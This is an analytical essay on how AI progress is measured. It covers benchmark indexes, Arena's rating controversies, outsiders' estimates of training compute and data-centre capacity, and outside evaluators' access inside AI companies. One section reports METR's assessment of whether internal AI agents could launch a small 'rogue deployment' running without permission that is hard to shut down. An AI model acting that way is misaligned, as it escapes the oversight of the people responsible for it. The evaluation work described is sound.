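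Doubling a time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress could appear to speed up as models move through the 2-to-30-minute range.

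Critics also doubt whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or serious penalties for mistakes, and that the sample of humans is small. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR largely agrees about the tasks. It compares the person in its measurements to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks and when people, rather than automatic checks, judged the whole result. Witkin's conclusion goes too far, though. Even if the tasks can't show how soon a company could do without its engineers, they can show that one model is much better than another at self-contained technical work.

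Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar case with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. It finds much shorter horizons in real work. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is good evidence against using the chart to forecast ordinary office work, but it doesn't directly test METR's figures, because employees choose which jobs to give a model and may give it harder ones as it improves.

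### Artificial Analysis and Arena

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method than Epoch. It runs the same tests on each model and takes a weighted average, so it doesn't need a statistical model to fill in missing scores. Its Intelligence Index covers areas such as coding, science questions and multi-step office tasks, and the firm measures price and speed separately. The disadvantage is that the scale changes when the tests do. When the firm switched to harder tests in January 2026, the top score fell from about 73 to about 50, though no model had become worse.

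In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in this index with 65, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 also led Epoch's index, where it had overtaken an OpenAI model. It is unsurprising that the two indexes had different previous leaders, since they use different tests and weights.

The founders of Artificial Analysis told the podcast *Latent Space* that the firm earns its money from subscriptions and from private benchmarking for companies, including AI developers. They said developers can't pay for a place in the public rankings, and that the firm sometimes tests models through accounts that don't carry its name so that a company can't give it a specially improved version. This precaution is useful, but some of the companies the firm ranks are still its customers.

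Arena (called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until January 2026) measures which models' answers people prefer. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Epoch leaves such ratings out of its index because the index's formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

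A big advantage of votes is that users keep asking new questions, so models have no fixed list of answers to learn. But voters can prefer a long, friendly or nicely formatted answer that is wrong. Arena now adjusts its ratings for length and formatting, though it can't adjust for mistakes that voters don't notice.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the project, which became a company in 2025. It raised $100 million that year from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the university's investment office, and another $150 million in January 2026. It sells evaluations to businesses and AI developers.

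### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The most detailed criticism of Arena, then called LMArena, came in April 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, analysed about two million votes and 243 models. It found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the result they preferred. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

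Picking the highest-rated version can raise a rating even when none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a typical error of 10 points. The highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points too high by luck. New votes after release should gradually correct that error, but they won't remove the advantage the company gains from picking the version whose style voters like best.

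The paper also found that votes were unevenly spread. Google had received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The imbalance matters because developers can train on the data. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests. ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the gain might well have been smaller with human voters.

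LMArena replied that it had publicly described its testing of unreleased models since March 2024, and that a company isn't being unfair to others by submitting more models. It saw no point in showing scores for models the public couldn't use. It also disputed the paper's figures on how often smaller developers' models appeared, but accepted that it should change how it chose models for contests. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but the paper's central claim doesn't depend on their motives, and LMArena didn't deny that private testing took place.

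The reply about equal access is weak because a large company can afford to build dozens of versions and a university group usually can't. Publishing the number of private versions behind each rating would let readers judge for themselves, without exposing the models a company decided not to release.

LMArena had already tightened its rules that month after a separate episode. Meta advertised a second-place rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating was for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. LMArena said that Meta hadn't followed its policy as intended, and published the contests so that others could examine them.

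### One number and many skills

Epoch's index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false, but defend it as a simplification that works fairly well. A model's index predicts its scores on most benchmarks reasonably closely. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. The index also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, even though METR measures difficulty in a completely different way.

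Some models do better or worse on a particular test than predicted from their overall index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A company choosing a model to write software would therefore make a mistake if it looked only at the overall index.

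Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, as its *Overview* explains. These help in those two fields, but they help less with work that is hard to score, because few benchmarks cover it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other skills may not have sped up in the same way. If checkable skills are improving fastest, an index built mainly from tests with checkable answers will tend to overstate general progress.

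Epoch AI describes its capability scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A small rise on a benchmark could be a huge practical advance, for instance if a model goes from never making a scientific breakthrough to occasionally making one. Scores can usually rank models, as Lewis accepts, but they can't establish how much better one is than another.

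I think this is right about real-world usefulness, and Epoch partly concedes it by warning that other things we care about may not be linear in ECI points. The index is easier to defend as a description of test results, because a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount whatever the starting score. But a steeper line on Epoch's chart isn't enough to show that AI progress has doubled in speed.

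### Scores that come from developers

Some of Epoch's data comes from the companies that made the models, and a company can leave out its worst results. Suppose a model averages 70% across ten tests, but its developer publishes only the five best scores. An index built from those five would place the model too high, and readers could not detect the error from the published scores.

Epoch reduces this risk by running some tests itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores even when they are unfavorable to the developer. This works best for well-known models with many outside results. For a newly released model, most of the available scores may come from the developer.

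A score can also mislead when the developer has left nothing out. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI ran its own test after o3's release and recorded a score of 10%. Both scores could be correct, but they aren't directly comparable. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have given its model more computing power or used a different selection of problems.

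Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks even when the testing is independent, and Epoch acknowledges that this can lead it to overestimate some models. Private questions make such training harder, which is one reason FrontierMath keeps most of its problems secret. Companies can also combine scores in private. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index with extra internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

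### Money and access

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had special access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced the o3 score, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Epoch also arranged to keep part of the material from OpenAI as a check.

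No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't check because the problems were secret and the agreement was verbal. Even if a company doesn't train its models on the questions, seeing them tells it what kinds of mathematics to train on.

The paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index raises a similar worry, because Google DeepMind funded it and two of its five authors worked there. The index is easier to defend because Epoch has full rights over it and publishes the code, so a critic can change an assumption and see whether Google's models move up or down. Epoch still uses judgement in choosing benchmarks, but readers can see which ones it chose.

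METR takes no money from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing. A company could withdraw those credits after an unwelcome result. METR's safeguard is a policy of publishing every estimate it is confident in once a model is public. But the policy doesn't require METR to test every model, and in May 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

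## How outsiders estimate the computing power behind AI

Training compute is a rough measure of how much work went into making a model, and it helps determine which models some laws cover. Companies often keep the number secret, so outsiders estimate it, mainly by calculating how much arithmetic the training must have required or by estimating how much the company's chips did. Outsiders can try both methods on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, because Meta published enough information about it.

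### Counting the arithmetic

A *dense* language model uses all its parameters on every token. For such a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two steps in training. To predict the next token, the software multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. If a developer trains on the same data twice, those tokens count twice.

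*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's paper gives the same total. The agreement isn't much of a check, though, because Meta may well have used the same formula.

The formula also leaves out some of the arithmetic in *attention*, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. The amount of arithmetic in that step depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of parameters. Nvidia, which makes the chips, gives a fuller count for this model of 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations per sequence of 8,192 tokens, or about 6.5 operations per parameter per token. That would raise the total by 9%, to 4.1 × 10²⁵. The difference hardly matters when people compare models from different years, but it would be larger for a model trained mostly on very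 long documents.

### Counting the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. It is well below 100% in large training runs, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from each other.

According to the model card, a short document Meta published with the 405B model, training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, and with that many running throughout, training would have taken about 78 days. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format for which Meta reports its utilisation. At that speed throughout, the chips would have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

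| Assumed utilisation | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 35% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Epoch AI considers 30–50% utilisation typical for large runs. Someone who assumed a figure in that range and knew everything else would estimate between 13% below and 45% above Meta's total, which is quite accurate for this kind of work.

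Meta reports a utilisation of 38–43%, which gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than Meta's own total. Lost time probably explains part of the gap. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over one 54-day period, mostly from hardware faults, and a single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Meta says useful training time was "higher than 90%". If the GPU-hours include the lost time, 41% utilisation for 90% of the hours gives about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the total from Nvidia's fuller count.

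Other mistakes can matter more than a wrong guess about utilisation. The H100's peak speed in 8-bit format is 1,979 trillion operations per second, so choosing the wrong format doubles the estimate. The model card also lists a total of 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three Llama 3.1 models, and using that total by accident adds 27%. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one chip for a week. Its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits, and this alone could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch prefers to count operations when it has the information.

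### When a company publishes none of this

For many closed models, outsiders don't know the number of parameters, training tokens or GPU-hours. Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute of these models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve showing how scores rise with compute among models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute at which a model would typically reach the closed model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the result less dependent on any one test. Epoch AI used this method for 11 models in a January 2025 analysis, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

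Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to compute because they also depend on data and training methods. A company with better data or methods can reach the same score with less compute, so an estimate based on its score will be too high. Epoch tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. Researchers also have to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the estimates are already based on an assumed relationship between the two.

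Price is a weaker clue. Big models cost more to run, so a high price suggests a big model, but it may also reflect a high profit margin. Even a good guess at the size isn't enough to use the first formula, which also requires the number of tokens.

Company statements help more but can be vague. Epoch AI mentions developers who give their training time as "months" or their data as "trillions" of points. Leaks and press reports sometimes supply missing details, as they did for GPT-4.

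### What a factor of 30 does to a trend

Each of Epoch AI's confidence labels describes a 90% interval:

| Label | Range | Range for an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | Within a factor of about 30 | 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶ |

Each model's record has a single confidence label for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain. The compute estimate can therefore be more certain than the label suggests.

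The top of the speculative range is about 900 times its bottom, so a regulator can't use it to tell whether a model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act. About 30 public models had passed that threshold by April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). This isn't a problem for Llama 3.1 405B, because every estimate given earlier is more than three times the threshold.

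In Epoch's January 2025 data, the training compute of leading language models from outside China had grown 4.8-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of 30 is a little over two years of growth, so a speculative estimate could place a model two years too far ahead or behind. Comparisons between two such estimates are even less certain. If one model appears to have used ten times as much compute as the other, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval runs from a 13-fold decrease to a 1,300-fold increase, so the apparent tenfold jump would be weak evidence of a real increase.

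Trends based on dozens of models are much more reliable than estimates for single models because many of the errors cancel out. Epoch's estimate of the growth rate fell only from 4.8 to 4.2 when it used just the largest model at each point in time, and adding the 11 benchmark-based estimates made no noticeable difference to the main results. Errors that change over time could still distort the trend. Companies have become more secretive, so a larger share of the recent estimates are guesses. Training methods also improve, so working backwards from benchmark scores may overstate the compute of newer models and make growth look faster than it is.

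### Sparse models, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The factor of 6 in the first formula applies when a model uses every parameter on every token and nearly all the compute goes into learning from existing text. Developers have moved away from both practices.

A *sparse* model has many sections, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, on 20 trillion tokens (all invented numbers). Counting only the active parameters gives an estimate of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company publishes only the total size, an outsider who assumes the model is dense will get 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 20 times too high.

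*Synthetic data* is text written by another model, and writing it also takes compute. A dense model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a 400-billion-parameter model needs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half as much. The formula gives only the second number. Whether the first belongs in the small model's total depends on the definition, and the question is harder if the company trains five models on the same text. Meta's paper has a mild example, in which the company used the 405B model to improve the two smaller Llama 3.1 models during post-training. The smaller models benefited from a very large training run that isn't included in their own compute counts.

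In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. If the model writes four attempts for every one it learns from, the writing takes 4 × 2 = 8 operations per parameter for each token it learns from, and the learning takes another 6, for a total of 14. That is more than double what the formula gives. Companies rarely publish the number of attempts. The hardware method is also less reliable here, because chips usually run further below peak speed when writing text one token at a time than when training on finished text.

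Epoch's guide to its estimates has an adjustment for sparse models but none for synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Epoch records compute for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, in a separate column from the main training compute. As post-training accounts for more of the compute used to make a frontier model, the main figure will cover less of the total.

### Data centres from above

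Because large data centres are hard to hide, Epoch AI can track them from outside. Its staff learn of sites from announcements, news reports and social media, and buy satellite images of them. They look for cooling equipment on the roof or outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories don't have.

Cooling equipment matters most because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much computing hardware a building can hold. Epoch counts and measures the cooling units and fans, then estimates their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit document implied almost exactly the same amount. Permits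 are also useful for counting diesel generators, which pollute the air, so their owners normally have to tell local authorities how many they plan to install.

To get from power to computing capacity, Epoch divides the power by what each chip and its supporting equipment use. It often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. It then converts the result to *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

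Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. This is far better than a speculative compute estimate, but the results can be badly wrong when someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch at first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic amount for its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch can't estimate their power from cooling equipment.

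### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. In January 2026 Musk announced that it had reached one gigawatt, or 1,000 MW. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images, one of the few ways outsiders could check his claim, suggested only 350 MW of cooling.

Epoch AI's record of the site, *Colossus 2*, traces the growth since then. In September 2025, Epoch counted 121 chillers, enough cooling for about 200 MW, and saw gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi that weren't fully connected. By October the turbines looked connected, and Epoch matched this stage to one in a SpaceX stock-market filing, which described a cluster of about 110,000 chips using 210 MW. Epoch estimated the site's power at 946 MW in June 2026, after two more expansions, and its computing capacity at the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s.

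The figure of 946 MW comes largely from the company. The stages in the filing add up to about 830 MW for the servers, and Epoch's standard allowance of 14% for other computing equipment brings the total to 946 MW. Epoch also used satellite images to estimate the power, getting about 850 MW from the cooling and 900 MW from the power supply. These estimates support the company's account fairly well, but would not have led to the same number on their own.

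The ranking also changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, in first place with 1,037 MW. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s, returning it to first place.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its computing capacity at 7% of what Colossus 2, an American site, had in June. With the late November figure for Colossus 2, it would be between 5% and 6%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 MW of power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The 170 MW is 18% of the power Colossus 2 had in June, so Horinger gets about 40% as much computing from each megawatt, because Huawei's chips are less efficient.

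Epoch had less help from the company at this site. To work out when buildings had started running, it looked for the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images and, at one building, for cars parked outside. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site had roughly 113,000 chips, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. Its cooling estimate for four buildings, one of them not yet running, was 286 MW, which it checked against a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Epoch also assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the whole Horinger development zone.

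ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports an official figure for the zone, which has 62 data-centre projects at various stages: it had 146,000 petaflops of computing power for AI. (A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Epoch's estimate for Huawei's site alone is 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. Both could be right if the official figure uses a 16-bit format, in which chips typically run at half the speed, but ABC Color doesn't give the format, so the official figure doesn't confirm or rule out Epoch's estimate.

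Capacity is also a poor guide to use. ABC Color cites an estimate by Tencent, a Chinese technology company, that the average utilisation of AI chips in China's computing centres was below 30%. If that is roughly right, comparing the number of chips in two countries could be quite misleading about how much work the chips do.

### How much of the world the data covers

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total, which Epoch estimates from chip sales. For the biggest buyers of Nvidia chips, Epoch combines Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending.

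Coverage used to be much lower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier dataset of about 500 systems that held only 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025. It included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China 15%. Pilz and colleagues considered this distribution broadly representative, but the dataset lacked at least 80% of world capacity, so the true shares could be noticeably different. Google, for instance, publishes very little about where it uses its own chips.

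The sites still missing are probably not a random sample. Epoch AI finds data centres under 100 MW harder to spot, and most of the sites it tracks are in the United States. Its published table of the largest data centres also has rows named "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's Omaha site, so adding up every row would count Omaha twice.

Some companies disclose information that makes estimation easier. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion assumes OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling each year. Epoch AI is less certain about Anthropic's computing power.

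### What the buildings can't show

The owner of a data centre is often not its user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, but Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Satellite images look much the same before and after a change of tenant. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and outsiders cannot tell from its cooling units how the three companies divide its capacity.

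Outsiders also can't see what the chips are doing. The same hardware can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 as it stood in June could have done as much computing in 12 hours as Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. A training run using the entire site for 90 days would have reached about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while one using a tenth of the site for 30 days would have reached 2 × 10²⁶, about 30 times less. Even a perfect estimate of the site's capacity can therefore leave the computing used in a particular training run as uncertain as in the estimates Epoch labels "speculative". The site's capacity is best treated as an upper limit, though a company that trains one model across several sites could exceed it.

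Dates are uncertain too. Epoch AI notes that new permits and images can lag behind events. Even an up-to-date image shows only when a building began to draw power, which may be months before or after a training run starts. If a large run fails or produces a disappointing model, outsiders might never find out.

These limits affect proposals to use satellites to check compliance with international agreements on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests satellites as one method among several, which seems right. Images could probably reveal a large data centre that a country had promised not to build, but inspectors would need information from the chips or the company's records to find a forbidden training run inside a permitted data centre.

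## What outside evaluators learn inside AI companies

Some AI companies now let outsiders question their staff, who know what the companies' chips are doing. Satellite images can't show that. METR, a nonprofit, does much of this work. It started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, also a nonprofit, and became a separate organisation under its present name in December 2023. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

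Outside evaluations vary a lot in depth. According to its list of updates, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026 and reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. It also sent staff into Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks each to look for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents. Its two broadest projects that year were an assessment of four companies in the spring and another of Anthropic alone in the autumn.

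Donors pay for this work, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is probably enough to buy its own computing time if a company withdrew its free credits, but METR couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

### What an evaluator gets to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

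With *black-box* access, evaluators can send requests to a model and read its answers. They can sometimes test versions the public never gets, such as one from partway through training or one not trained to refuse harmful requests. They can also be shown the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering. This helps them tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it declined to.

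*Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and may let evaluators train the model further on their own data. *White-box* access covers everything, including all the activity inside the network.

If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. With access to token probabilities, the evaluator could calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce it.

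Information about the model can matter just as much. It covers the training data, how the company sets the model up for users, internal test results, and the safeguards. A company may share as little as a yes or no answer. OpenAI, for instance, once assured METR that its own results didn't contradict METR's findings. A company may also share as much as its full internal test reports and transcripts, so evaluators can check them for mistakes.

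Evaluators are often short of time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who have three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests, because they don't have time to design new ones or rerun those that failed.

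Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Models with significantly better capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Very large jumps in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

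They match these levels to three phrases in the EU code, which asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail. Confusingly, "best practice" corresponds to AL1, the lowest level, while "the state of the art" corresponds to AL2 and "more innovative" processes to AL3.

Companies have reasons to hesitate. An evaluator who can see token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and one who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers. They are probably right about deliberate theft of a model, but break-ins at the evaluator are harder to rule out. METR disclosed in August that attackers had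 stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The three levels suit a test of one model for dangerous abilities. They don't cover interviews with staff or records of how fast a company's research is progressing, both of which METR relied on heavily in its two big assessments of 2026.

### Four companies in one report

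METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. This is only black-box access on the scale above, but the companies also supplied a wide range of private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

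METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which private facts METR could disclose. METR used the approved facts, its own tests and published material to write a single public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected that to change considerably within months.

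Evaluators can't answer this kind of question with an ordinary pre-release test, because the risk comes from models used inside the company, possibly long before customers see them. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described regular assessments of whole companies as much more promising for such risks than the usual testing of a single model at release. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

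METR is unusually frank about the compromises it made. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without a public announcement. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

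The most serious of these is that a company can leave without the public being told. If five companies join an assessment and the one with the worst results leaves, the public report will cover only the other four, and readers won't know that one is missing. Readers also won't know if a company that dislikes its private report threatens to leave and the evaluator softens the wording. Nothing public suggests that either happened here, but under these rules the public wouldn't know if it had.

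METR's wish to stay on good terms with the companies affected smaller decisions too. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. That last choice makes the report much less useful for tracking the frontier, since readers can learn roughly what the leading companies' agents could do but not which company's were most capable.

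A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which was largely true in the spring of 2026. But a company that refused to take part would have told the public nothing, and METR did win one important concession. It didn't have to submit its reports for approval, as some of its earlier agreements had required.

### How fast Anthropic is improving

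METR doubted Anthropic's account of AI-assisted research well before going inside the company to measure it. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

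The assessment that followed ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had far better evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included:

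- test scores for internal models
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, going back years
- the computing power used in many kinds of training
- headcount, and which staff were behind which advances
- the amount of code written and the money spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own

Even this access had limits. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers know about this partial withdrawal, though they would not know about an exit from the spring pilot.

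METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. In one year Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
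| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The second row deserves more attention than it usually gets. The 95% interval describes the uncertainty within one method of analysis, and it comfortably excludes "no change". But METR could reasonably have used other methods, and one of them gives 1.1, which is barely an acceleration.

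The third row is also awkward. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent speed-up only corrects that error. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR's team had thought a marked acceleration in AI progress would be surprising, since research tends to get harder and progress has depended on ever more computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most but not all of those who worked on the project came to believe that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text.

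### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI raises Anthropic's rate of improvement from about 1.2 times the old rate to about 1.9 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, didn't cause the acceleration. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with a doubling due to AI. But other causes remain possible, such as better ideas from the company's researchers. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and believes AI's share has grown since then.

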